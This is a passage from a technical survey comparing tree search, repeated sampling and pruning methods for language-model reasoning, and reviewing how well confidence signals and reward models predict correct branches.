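The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. The test takes the difference in accuracy between two methods on each problem set, ranks the differences by size, and compares the ranks of the wins with the ranks of the losses. A p-value below 0.05 means that a result this lopsided would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. By that threshold, best-of-8 was significantly better than greedy search, the majority vote and greedy best-first search, but not significantly better than beam search or Monte Carlo tree search.

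Monte Carlo tree search has a lower average than the majority vote but a much higher p-value because of a single problem set. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark, it scored 31.7%, while best-of-8 scored 74.0% and beam search about 73.5%. A gap that large may reflect a technical fault. The low score reduces the average considerably but counts as only one loss in a rank-based test. Without that set, Monte Carlo tree search would average 73.0%, level with or slightly ahead of best-of-8 at 72.6%, while using eleven times as many tokens.

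Greedy best-first search failed mainly because it kept switching to whichever unfinished node scored highest and reached a final answer only 52.7% of the time.

Most of the tree searches had an advantage over best-of-8 because they used more tokens. Beam search generated as many tokens per problem as about 20 independent chains, and Monte Carlo tree search as many as about 87. But greedy search used about a third fewer tokens than best-of-8 and scored only 1.1 points lower, so a fair comparison would be with best-of-5 or best-of-6, which the study did not include.

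At least one of the generator's eight chains was right on 79.8% of problems on average, so selection by the reward model missed an available right answer on about 7% of all problems. Cinquin and colleagues also tried a rule that keeps sampling next steps until another sample is unlikely to raise the best score enough to justify the extra computation. It reached 71.4%, no better than simple greedy search, which suggests that finding higher-scoring steps did not lead to better solutions.

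The experiment used one generator and one scorer, so it cannot show that trees fail in general. With 23 problem sets, the test could also miss a real difference of about a point, and the averages weight small and large sets equally. Monte Carlo tree search led best-of-8 by 10 points on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME, but 10 points is only three of the 30 problems on each exam. The experiment shows that a scorer can be good enough to choose among finished solutions without being good enough to guide a search. Cinquin and colleagues expect the same result from other reward models with similar weaknesses, such as lower reliability on steps far from the final answer.

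### When a larger budget hurts

Tree search can outperform repeated sampling when each method produces few solutions, then fall behind as the number grows. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one solution is correct. They used two 7-billion-parameter models and scorers trained to guide the search. On GSM8K, with a process reward model, beam search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one finished solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, with a scorer trained to predict whether a partial solution would succeed, repeated sampling overtook beam search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

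These comparisons match the number of finished solutions, not the number of tokens. The search sampled eight candidate steps for every path it kept, so it generated roughly eight times as much text as independent sampling for the same number of solutions. The search would compare less favorably if both methods had the same token budget.

The disadvantage was largest on hard problems, where people have the most reason to search. On the hardest level of MATH, the search with the success-predicting scorer led independent sampling by 7.0 points with one solution but trailed it by 23.9 points with 32 solutions. Without that level in the training data, the search led by only 1.2 points with one solution and trailed by 32.8 points with 32.

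False prunes explain most of the failures. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues examined, the scorer had at some step rejected every path that could still have led to the right answer. They identified such paths by completing each one 4 or 16 times and checking whether any completion was right. However, coverage favours independent sampling because its solutions are more varied, and a user who cannot check answers still has to choose one of the 32 solutions.

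*Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, March 2026) reports experiments in which search became less accurate as its budget grew. The search method was modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Each *simulation* follows a path down the tree, adds possible next sentences at its end, scores them with a trained network, and passes the value back up the path. A formula directs simulations towards nodes with high values or few visits. After the last simulation, the program favours the next sentence with the most visits.

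With larger budgets, this search put most of its visits into a few options and neglected others that might have been better. Ugadiarov and colleagues changed how it chooses among the options at the root in two ways:

- **Gumbel sampling.** The program adds a random number from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each candidate sentence. It then keeps the M candidates with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing M candidates according to their probabilities without drawing any of them twice.
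- **Sequential halving.** The program divides the simulations equally among the candidates, discards the worse half, and repeats. With 8 candidates and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation, the best four then get two each, and the best two get four each.

Sequential halving is a pruning rule, but it gives every candidate the same number of trials before each cut. The table shows average accuracy over various settings of the search:

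| Budget | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, changed | Game of 24, original | Game of 24, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

In a separate GSM8K test with 50 simulations, the modified method reached 60.1% accuracy. Removing sequential halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing Gumbel sampling lowered it by 1.7. The model and scorer stayed the same, so the original search had been failing partly because of how it distributed its simulations.

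Best-of-32 scored 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens. Small trees did slightly better with 500 to 2,000 tokens, which is evidence for search at low budgets. The large trees used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens, enough for roughly 150 independent chains, but Ugadiarov and colleagues did not test that many. Even the changed method gained only half a point on GSM8K from the medium to the large budget, which used more than twice the tokens. The generator was Llama 2, a small 2023 model that the team had trained further on each task.

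Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, matched budgets more closely. Every method could generate up to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem and returned the finished answer that a reward model scored highest. They also designed a version of Monte Carlo tree search that takes the remaining budget into account. As tokens run out, it explores less, opens fewer new branches, and concentrates on finishing promising ones. Averaged over the three budgets, accuracy was:

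| Model and problems | Repeated sampling | Plain tree search | Budget-aware tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, hardest MATH level | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hardest MATH level | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, hardest MATH level | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, AIME | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

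Plain tree search lost to repeated sampling in five of the six comparisons, while the budget-aware version won all six. But its leads are small, and on the 60 AIME problems they amount to about two problems at most. The budget also excludes prompts and the reward model's compute, so counting them might erase the advantage.

With a very small token budget, a tree search may not produce an answer. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested a method based on Monte Carlo tree search with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 MATH problems. It failed to complete any solution for 74% of the problems when given 3,000 tokens per problem, and for 31% when given 10,000.

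### Earlier evidence on evaluators

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) examined how accurate an evaluator must be for tree search to be worthwhile, using models from 2023. CodeLlama 13B wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. The team compared tree search with choosing the best of five complete programs. To control the evaluator's accuracy, they built an evaluator from the known answers and reversed its scores at random in a set share of cases.

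Tree search did worse than best-of-5 when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, and it improved sharply at about 90% accuracy. This threshold applies to short programs and a particular search. Since mistakenly pruned branches accumulate with depth, a longer problem would need a more accurate evaluator.

The real evaluators fell short of the threshold on the database tasks. The strongest overall was a version of CodeLlama trained to judge queries and given the results of running them. It ranked the correct query above a wrong one 88.5% of the time on Spider and 85.1% on Bird. With that evaluator, tree search scored 67.5% on Spider and best-of-5 scored 70.3%. On Bird, the scores were 21.7% and 23.7%. With a perfect evaluator on Spider, tree search rose to 76.2% and best-of-5 to 71.0%, which was the study's only statistically significant advantage for tree search.

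Tree search was also 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it completed each partial program several times before scoring it. Chen and colleagues had tried skipping these completions, but the language models did not judge unfinished programs well.

DeepSeek ran into a related problem when it tried to train a model with Monte Carlo tree search, an approach it later abandoned. The team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags and ran searches guided by a value model, which estimates how promising a partial solution is. They then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and any weakness in the value model affects every step of the search.

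According to the report, Monte Carlo tree search guided by a pre-trained value model can still improve a finished model's answers. Researchers have since returned to using search in training. *DeepSearch* (2025), for example, builds Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### Tasks with checks that a program can run

The case for search over independent sampling is strongest when a program can check partial work exactly. A proof assistant, for example, can reject an invalid step in a formal proof before the model builds on it, although a valid step may still not lead to a complete proof. A program that verifies only finished answers helps independent sampling just as much, since the user can generate chains until one passes.

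In Chen and colleagues' database experiments, simple checks made the evaluator much more accurate. CodeLlama 13B chose the correct query only 58.2% of the time on Spider and 49.4% on Bird, close to chance. Automatically rejecting queries that would not run raised these figures to 78.7% and 78.8%, and adding the queries' results raised them to 83.6% and 79.6%. With the trained evaluator, the same checks raised best-of-5 on Spider from 61.5% to 70.3% and tree search from 56.0% to 67.5%, a larger gain that still left tree search behind.

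Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search often brings gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming. But they measure those gains against a single chain in which the model always takes its most probable token, not against many chains using the same total compute. They also warn that search is inefficient when evaluation takes up most of the compute, and suggest devoting roughly 20% to 30% of it to evaluation.

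Search should have its largest advantage over independent sampling on long planning problems, as in the idealized example from *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, where an independent chain almost never gets every step right. But if the rules are exact enough to write down, an ordinary search program like those in Katz and colleagues' tests is the better choice. A tree of model calls is most useful when a program can test an attempt but cannot list the sensible next steps, as in repairing software or designing experiments.

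*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Arbor, a system that builds a tree of research hypotheses and tests each one by running experiments. Across six tasks with complete cost records, Arbor used 20 to 43 million tokens, about as many as systems that followed a single line of research, and made larger gains on most tasks.

Many of Arbor's hypotheses improved the score on the data used during the search, but the system adopted a change only if it also helped on separate data. This reduces the risk of selecting changes that exploit quirks of the search evaluation. The comparison does not settle whether branching itself caused the gains. A fairer comparison would be with several independent research runs that use the same total number of tokens and the same final check.

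### Weak evaluators or unnecessary trees

The trees may have done poorly because their evaluators are too weak, in which case better evaluators would make trees worthwhile. The other main possible explanation is that models trained to reason no longer need trees, because a model that can check its work and backtrack within one chain gains little from an outside program that does the same.

The second explanation, that trained reasoning has made trees unnecessary, cannot account for most of the failures described above, because they involve models that lacked such reasoning or were not using it. Cinquin's team used an ordinary mathematics model, Yu's team used models from 2023 and 2024, and Chen's team used CodeLlama. Miyamoto and colleagues included Qwen3 32B, which can reason at length, but they switched that ability off.

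Experiments that improve only the evaluator provide the most direct support for the first explanation. On Spider, tree search went from 2.8 points behind to 5.2 points ahead when given a perfect evaluator. In Potamitis and colleagues' tests on the Game of 24, a perfect evaluator raised the average score of all three search strategies.

Miyamoto and colleagues also ran a less direct test on physics problems. Lacking a suitable reward model for physics, they completed each unfinished node five times and scored it by how many completions matched the known answer. Plain tree search, which had mostly lost to repeated sampling in mathematics, now beat it by 23.7% to 14.7% with Qwen2.5 7B and by 32.6% to 24.0% with Qwen3 32B. The evaluator may not explain all of this improvement, because the subject had also changed and the extra completions probably did not count towards the budget. More importantly,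 the answers would not be known in real use, so the result shows how much a very good evaluator could add, not what tree search can currently achieve.

Evidence for the second explanation comes mainly from tasks that reasoning models have almost solved. For example, the best model in Potamitis and colleagues' tests solved nearly all of its Game of 24 puzzles from a plain prompt. A tree can add little there, but this result does not show how much one would add on problems the model usually fails.

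A test could separate the explanations by giving a reasoning model a near-perfect evaluator of partial work and comparing a tree with parallel chains at the same number of tokens. If the tree still did no better, weak evaluators could not be the reason. Such tests appear to be rare, probably in part because they need so many tokens. Miyamoto and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning because it would have used much of the token budget. Even their largest budget, 30,000 tokens, would cover only three complete chains at the 8,793 tokens that DeepSeek-R1 averaged on competition problems.

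## Measurements of how well confidence signals predict a good branch

If tree search disappoints mainly because its evaluators are weak, that weakness should be measurable without running a search. A researcher can score many partial solutions, let the model finish all of them, and compare the scores with the results. Studies of this kind report anything from chance-level to fairly good predictions, but they use different signals and predict different outcomes.

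### How a program obtains each signal

The cheapest signals use the probabilities that the model computes for each next token anyway. *Entropy* measures how widely a distribution q spreads over its options v:

H(q) = −Σ q(v) ln q(v)

Suppose three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.80. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it would be about 0.11, and with one certain token it would be 0. A program usually averages the entropy over a stretch of text. *Perplexity* uses only the tokens w₁ … wₙ that the software actually picked:

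PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln q(wⱼ))

Perplexity is 1 if every chosen token had a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes less predictable. "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tested the inverse of perplexity, which is the length-adjusted probability of the text, as a voting weight.

A program can also prompt the model to state its confidence. The prompts in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) ask for a decimal between 0 and 1, a single digit, or one of the words "low", "medium" and "high". A coarse scale produces ties; for example, if 16 branches each receive one of three words, at least six share a rating.

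*P(True)* avoids most ties. The model rates its answer as 0 or 1, and the program uses the probability of the token "1" as the score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that this rating takes about 20 extra prompt tokens and one generated token, because the software can reuse its stored computation for the chain. An evaluator that reasons before it gives a label, as in Tree of Thoughts, generates more tokens.

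Agreement between samples, the basis of self-consistency, requires no rating. But the program has to complete an unfinished branch several times to measure agreement for it, which can easily take more compute than pruning would save.

A less expensive option is to make the model answer early. The program interrupts a chain, appends text such as "Final answer:", and reads the model's probabilities p for the candidate answers. The chain then continues from the point of interruption. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ParaTempo*, convert the probabilities into a score between 0 and 1:

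C = exp(−H(p))

If three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is exp(−0.80) ≈ 0.45, the same as for 2.2 equally likely answers.

A process reward model requires running a second network that reads the text. Cinquin and colleagues define the ideal score as the probability that at least one continuation of a node leads to a correct solution. That definition suits puzzles with dead ends, but it is too generous for a reasoning model, since nearly any text can continue with "wait, that is wrong" and a fresh start. For pruning, the score should measure how often the model would actually recover.

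Predictors can also use the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes while processing each token. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from these numbers. Running one takes almost no compute, but it requires access to the model's internals and a set of labelled examples, which can take a lot of compute to produce. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labelled each partial chain for its predictor, STOP, by completing the chain many times, for example 32, and using the share of correct completions as the label.

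### Fluent, settled or correct

Suppose a chain contains the line 3 × 17 = 41 and then adds 9 to get 50. The second step follows almost automatically from the first, so its tokens have high probabilities and low entropy. The model may also keep the answer 50 for the rest of the chain. But 3 × 17 is 51, so the right answer is 60. A wrong branch can therefore have both fluent text and a stable answer.

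Low token entropy and low perplexity indicate fluent text, while early-answer confidence indicates whether the model has settled on an answer. Early-answer confidence is useful for stopping a chain when further text would not change its vote, but discarding branches that are probably wrong requires a signal for correctness.

The preliminary study in *ParaTempo* measured how well three signals predict a settled answer. It ran two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, on three recent sets of competition mathematics problems, with 16 chains per problem, generating over 90 million tokens. Every 500 tokens, it made each chain answer early. It counted a chain as stable at that point if its most probable answer stayed the same at the next five checks (2,500 tokens).

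The study reports the results as *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms at every threshold. This equals the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen stable case above a randomly chosen unstable one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ones give 1.

| Signal | AUC for a stable answer | Average change between checks |
|---|---|---|
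| Token entropy | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Perplexity | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Early-answer confidence | 0.71 | 0.26 |

The two token signals predicted good branches at close to chance and fluctuated about twice as much from one check to the next. The team thinks this is because the signals respond mostly to wording. A model may assign similar probabilities to two ways of beginning a sentence without being uncertain about the answer.

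Early-answer confidence leads partly because the program computed both its score and the stability label from the same early answers. More importantly, none of these figures measures correctness. If a chain settles on 50 in the example above, any signal that predicted it would settle counts as successful, whether or not 50 is the right answer.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) cut reasoning chains off at various points, prompted the model to conclude, sampled eight continuations from each cut, and computed the entropy of the eight answers. Entropy fell along the chain in much the same way for different models and difficulty levels. It ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong, so agreement between continuations of one chain mainly shows that the chain has reached a conclusion. Agreement between independent chains is stronger evidence that an answer is correct,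 because those chains do not share an opening that may contain the error.

Longer reasoning can also make a model's confidence less reliable. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), small models answering questions with built-in traps became more confident when given a larger reasoning budget, but their accuracy did not rise proportionally. The paper limits this claim to small models and this kind of task. If the effect is more general, a pruning program that compares chains of different lengths would tend to favour the longer ones.

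### Comparing answers to the same question

A pruning program has to choose among branches of one question, but most studies pool answers to many questions. Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example of how this can mislead. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and always states a confidence of 0.95 for the first half and 0.05 for the second. These scores match the true success rates exactly, and their AUC over all answers is 0.95. But every answer to a given question has the same score, so the scores can't help a program choose among them.

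Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured *within-question discrimination*, which is how often a right answer has a higher score than a wrong answer to the same question. They tested nine non-reasoning models on four sets of questions, with 30 complete chains per question.

The table also gives the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers. If the answers a model rates at 80% are right 80% of the time, that group's gap is zero. The errors below were measured after the team rescaled each signal.

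| Signal | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Chains saved in a weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-adjusted probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated signal was the worst at picking the right answer. Calibration is separate from ranking, since rescaling the scores can repair calibration without changing their order. A program that keeps the top b branches needs only the order, while one with a fixed threshold also needs a given score to mean the same thing on every question.

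In the earlier example of 64 chains cut to 16, one chain in ten was right, and the survivors needed about a 15.5% chance of being right for pruning to do as well as using the same compute on complete chains. If the scores of right and wrong chains follow bell curves of equal width, a signal that orders 62.3% of pairs correctly would raise the survivors' chance to 15.6%, just enough to break even before counting the compute used for checking. A signal that orders 80% of pairs correctly would raise it to about 26%. P(True) had the advantage of judging complete answers, whereas the program in the example prunes after a fifth of the chain.

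The last column of the table shows that even a weak signal can be useful if the program does not prune with it. Taubenfeld and colleagues weighted each chain's vote by its confidence. With P(True), a weighted vote over 10 chains was as accurate as an unweighted vote over 18.6. A low score only reduces a correct chain's weight in the vote, whereas pruning would remove the chain. However, weighted voting requires the model to finish every chain.

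### Step scores far from the end

Process reward models are trained to score unfinished solutions, so they should be better suited to pruning. Cinquin and colleagues tested this with the same scorer and generator as in their search experiments. Near the end of a solution, a step's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the chain's final answer was right. Ten steps earlier, the correlation was about 0.37. If roughly 70% of the chains were right and the scores followed bell curves, these correlations would correspond to AUCs of about 0.81 and 0.73.

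The scorer was trained on two of the 23 problem sets, GSM8K and MATH, and its scores correlated more strongly with correctness on those two than on the others. The difference persisted until about 30 steps before the end, where both correlations were similarly low. The generator often already does well on problems that resemble the training data, so the scorer is least reliable where a search could help most.

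These correlations pool different questions, so they probably partly reflect question difficulty rather than branch quality. Difficulty may also contribute to the drop with distance, because the figure for ten steps from the end includes only solutions longer than ten steps, which tend to belong to harder problems.

Some of the drop would occur even with a perfect scorer. If a half-finished solution has a 60% chance of success, the best possible score is 0.6, and the solution will still fail 40% of the time. When all branches have the same chance of success, no signal can do better than an AUC of 0.5. A low early correlation therefore does not prove that the scorer is bad, but it still limits early pruning.

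Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the scores of unfinished solutions give useful but unreliable guidance. This explains why their Monte Carlo tree search, which used only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best on average among the tree searches.

### A route-planning test with known answers

Measurements are more precise when the right choice is known at every step. Qian and colleagues tested this kind of case with 24 travelling-salesman problems, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through 50 cities. An exact solver found the shortest tour for each problem. The language model Ministral-3-14B then scored eight candidates for the next city at several points along the tour, up to 16 times each. The researchers selected some of these points as hard choices, where the next city on the shortest tour is not the nearest one. The table compares the results of averaging 16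 scores per candidate with what random scores would give.

| | Random scores | Ordinary choices | Hard choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the optimal city | 4.5 | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Optimal city removed when keeping four | 50% | 52.1% | 64.4% |
| Optimal city removed when keeping six | 25% | 24.0% | 39.1% |

The scores were no better than random at the ordinary choices and worse than random at the hard ones. With one score per candidate, the average ranks were 4.64 and 5.11, practically the same as with 16. At the hard choices, averaging narrowed the gap between the top score and the optimal city's score from 20.5 points to 12.3, but it barely improved the order of the candidates. The team's theorem on biased evaluators describes this pattern.

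The errors also built up along the tour. The program preserved the optimal route through all the inspected choices in none of the 24 problems when it kept four cities at each hard choice, and in one when it kept six.

The test is strict because it counts only the shortest tour as correct. Removing the optimal city is therefore a false prune even if another city would lead to a tour that is barely longer. The test also involves one fairly small model on a geometric task that is poorly suited to language models. Still, it shows that averaging many scores can produce stable numbers without making selection any better than random.

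### Models that check their own answers

A finished answer should be easier to judge than a partial one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 judges finished answers to three kinds of problem that a program can check exactly: the Game of 24, graph colouring (giving connected points different colours) and Blocksworld (a block-stacking planning puzzle). GPT-4 judged each answer either directly or after reasoning step by step.

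| Task | Right answers rejected, direct | Wrong answers accepted, direct | Right answers rejected, step by step | Wrong answers accepted, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% | 60.2% | 10.7% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% | 23.9% | 7.6% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4's direct judgments were right 72.4% of the time, but a checker that rejected every proposed colouring would have scored 76.4%, because most of them were wrong. GPT-4 often invented connections between points in the graph. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equals 24 and still marked it as wrong.

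Step-by-step checking gave the most encouraging result, raising accuracy in the Game of 24 from 87.0% to 98.8%. However, it used 17 times as many output tokens and more than doubled the cost of a check, which could cancel much of the saving from pruning.

Stechly and colleagues also let GPT-4 propose an answer, check it and try again for up to 15 rounds. In the Game of 24, success was 5% for a single answer, 3% with direct self-checks, 32% with step-by-step self-checks, and 38% when an ordinary program checked the answers and reported the errors. In Blocksworld, self-checking raised success from 40% to 55%, but a program that pointed out the first error raised it to 87%. On graph colouring, self-checking reduced success from 16% to 2%, because GPT-4 kept rejecting its correct answers and replacing them with worse ones.

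Partial solutions are harder to judge than complete ones. Checking (19 − 13) × 4 takes two calculations, but deciding whether 4, 13 and 19 can still reach 24 may require trying many combinations. The error rates above are therefore probably too low for a similar evaluator inside a tree. On the other hand, GPT-4 is an old model, and reasoning models check their work step by step without being told to.

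Evidence on whether stronger models make better judges is mixed. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) concludes that larger models excel in Tree of Thoughts as generators, not as evaluators. But when Chen and colleagues had various models judge finished database queries and programs, GPT-4 did best on all three datasets. With additional training, the much smaller CodeLlama 13B matched GPT-3.5, so a specialized judge can replace a general one and be cheaper to run.

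### Predictors that learn from the chain

Trained predictors have the best published results. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden states of two 8-billion-parameter models working on 1,500 MATH problems. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of 0.84. A predictor based on token entropy and length had an AUC of at most 0.59.

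Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, though, so the probe must mostly be detecting how hard the question is. Half of the problems came from the easy levels of MATH, where Qwen3-8B was right 85.1% of the time, and half from the hard levels, where it was right 32.1% of the time. Knowing only which half a problem belongs to would give an AUC of about 0.77. Within the easy and hard halves, the probe's AUC after four tokens fell to 0.77 and 0.72, and the problems in each half still vary in difficulty. David generated one chain per problem, so the experiment cannot show whether the probe would distinguish a good branch from a bad one on the same problem. The probe could help a program decide how many branches to open.

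*CALIBER* (2026) relies on the same distinction. It trains a model to state its confidence before reasoning, as an estimate of whether it can solve the question at all, and again afterwards, as an estimate of whether its particular answer is right. The training improved calibration on mathematics and question answering without a substantial loss of accuracy. Only the second estimate is relevant to choosing among branches, since all branches share the same question, and the model gives it after the chain is complete.

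Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, came closer to judging work in progress by training probes to judge the intermediate answers in a chain. A long chain often contains several, because the model reaches an answer and then tries another approach. The probes judged each answer from the hidden state at the end of the passage that produced it. The researchers tested six reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic problems. Most probes had AUCs above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9 on AIME problems. Their calibration errors were mostly 0.1 or less. Probes on a comparable model without reasoning training did much worse, which suggests that this training makes hidden states more informative about correctness.

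The probes did less well on unfamiliar problems. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH still ranked intermediate answers on the AIME fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on the AIME itself. But its calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.28, so a confidence threshold chosen on MATH would stop the wrong number of chains on the AIME. A probe trained on grade-school mathematics ranked answers to logic problems barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56.

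On MATH, the probes were 79% accurate at the end of a passage, but their accuracy was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through and 10 points lower halfway through. Much of the information appears just before the model writes the answer. The team used the probes to end a chain once an intermediate answer looked right, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. This use is safer than pruning because a mistaken low score only lets the chain run longer.

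Token probabilities become more useful when a predictor learns from how they change along a chain. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026), classifiers trained on these changes predicted correctness on GSM8K with an AUC of up to 0.80 after 300 tokens, and the AUC rose as they received more of the chain. GSM8K problems are grade-school level, so 300 tokens may be a large part of the solution. The predictor in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) receives only the curve of token confidence over a complete chain, without the question, the text or the answer, so anything it learns about correctness must come from the confidence values. Average entropy may therefore give weak results partly because averaging discards the shape of the curve.

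Pruning requires telling apart unfinished chains for the same question, and there is less evidence on this. *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) plots average confidence over the course of 32 chains for each of three AIME problems. The curves for right and wrong chains overlapped heavily with a method based on token confidence and with earlier process reward models. With the paper's own trained verifier, confidence usually rose along the right chains and stayed lower along the wrong ones. Three problems are too few to establish a general result, and the averages do not show how often the verifier would rank a wrong chain above a right one.

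*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls calibration at intermediate steps "largely underexplored", because most methods focus on the final answer. It proposes changing the reasoning model rather than only the predictor. During training, a small probe estimates how likely each partial chain is to lead to a correct answer, and the model is rewarded for widening the confidence gap between correct and incorrect steps in the same chain.

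## Trials of pruning inside search trees

Confidence signals rank the unfinished branches of a single question poorly, but several pruning methods reportedly cut the computation used in tree search by 75% or more with little loss of accuracy. A more cautious method saves about 10%. Part of the difference lies in what the methods remove. Some avoid opening unnecessary branches or merge branches that repeat each other, which should be easier than predicting which branch will fail.

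### Branching only when needed

Tree of Thoughts generates several next thoughts at every node, even where only one sensible step exists. *Chain-in-Tree* (Li, 2025) adds a test before each expansion. In the direct-prompt version, the generator writes one next step, and a judge model rates it from 1 (optional) to 4 (unavoidable). If the rating is high enough, the program accepts the step without generating alternatives. Otherwise, it branches as usual and reuses the step as a candidate.

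Li added the test to Tree of Thoughts and to two methods based on Monte Carlo tree search. The problems were the first 100 from GSM8K and the first 100 with numeric answers from Math500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. The table shows accuracy for Tree of Thoughts with the direct-prompt test, and the reduction in total running time compared with the full tree.

| Generator | Judge | Problems | Single chain | Full tree | Tree with test | Time saved |
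|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 96% | 98% | 97% | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | Math500 | 79% | 87% | 86% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 68% | 79% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Math500 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | 68% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-32B | Math500 | 34% | 39% | 36% | 40% |

Li reports savings of 75% to 85% in tokens, calls and time. The stronger model's results fit that range, but across all 14 combinations of model, search method and problem set, the time saved ranged from 40% to 82% and reached 75% in only seven. When Llama 3 8B judged its own steps on Math500, the search did worse than a single chain, probably because the model accepted too many steps as unavoidable. With a stronger judge, the search recovered most of the loss but saved much less time.

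The self-consistency version of the test needs no rating. The generator writes several next steps, a model groups those that mean the same, and the program skips branching if the largest group contains at least half of them. This version saves less because the generator writes the alternatives before the program decides whether to branch.

This version was also less stable. When Li used one call to sort all the steps into groups, the search needed more computation than the full tree in four of the 14 settings, and total time rose by 63% in the worst case. Comparing the steps in pairs caused this failure in only one setting. Even in the failing Math500 settings with the stronger judge, the test reduced the number of calls on 73% to 83% of problems, but a minority of unusually deep or wide searches offset the reduction. Li proves that the test never increases the number of generator calls when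 the searches have the same depth and no path finishes early, but real searches can run longer once their path changes.

The direct-prompt test saved much less on Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved five of ten problems with a full tree and two with a single line of reasoning. The direct-prompt test cut the cost by 21% and solved four. The self-consistency test cut it by 81% but solved only two, no more than a single line of reasoning. Ten problems are too few to estimate accuracy reliably, but the contrast with GSM8K is large.

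A program can also decide once per question whether to start a tree search. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) describes a gate that samples k ordinary chains and computes the entropy of their final answers. If the entropy is below a threshold, the program returns the most common answer. Otherwise it starts a tree search. With five chains, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 and a two-two-one split has 1.05, so with a threshold of 0.8 the program would start a tree search only in the second case.

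The chains use compute even when a tree follows. If a tree takes as much compute as 20 chains and the gate uses five, the gate saves compute only when fewer than 75% of questions go on to a tree. A more serious weakness is that a model can make the same mistake in every chain. The entropy is then zero, and the program returns the wrong answer without searching, although a search might have helped.

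### Merging duplicates

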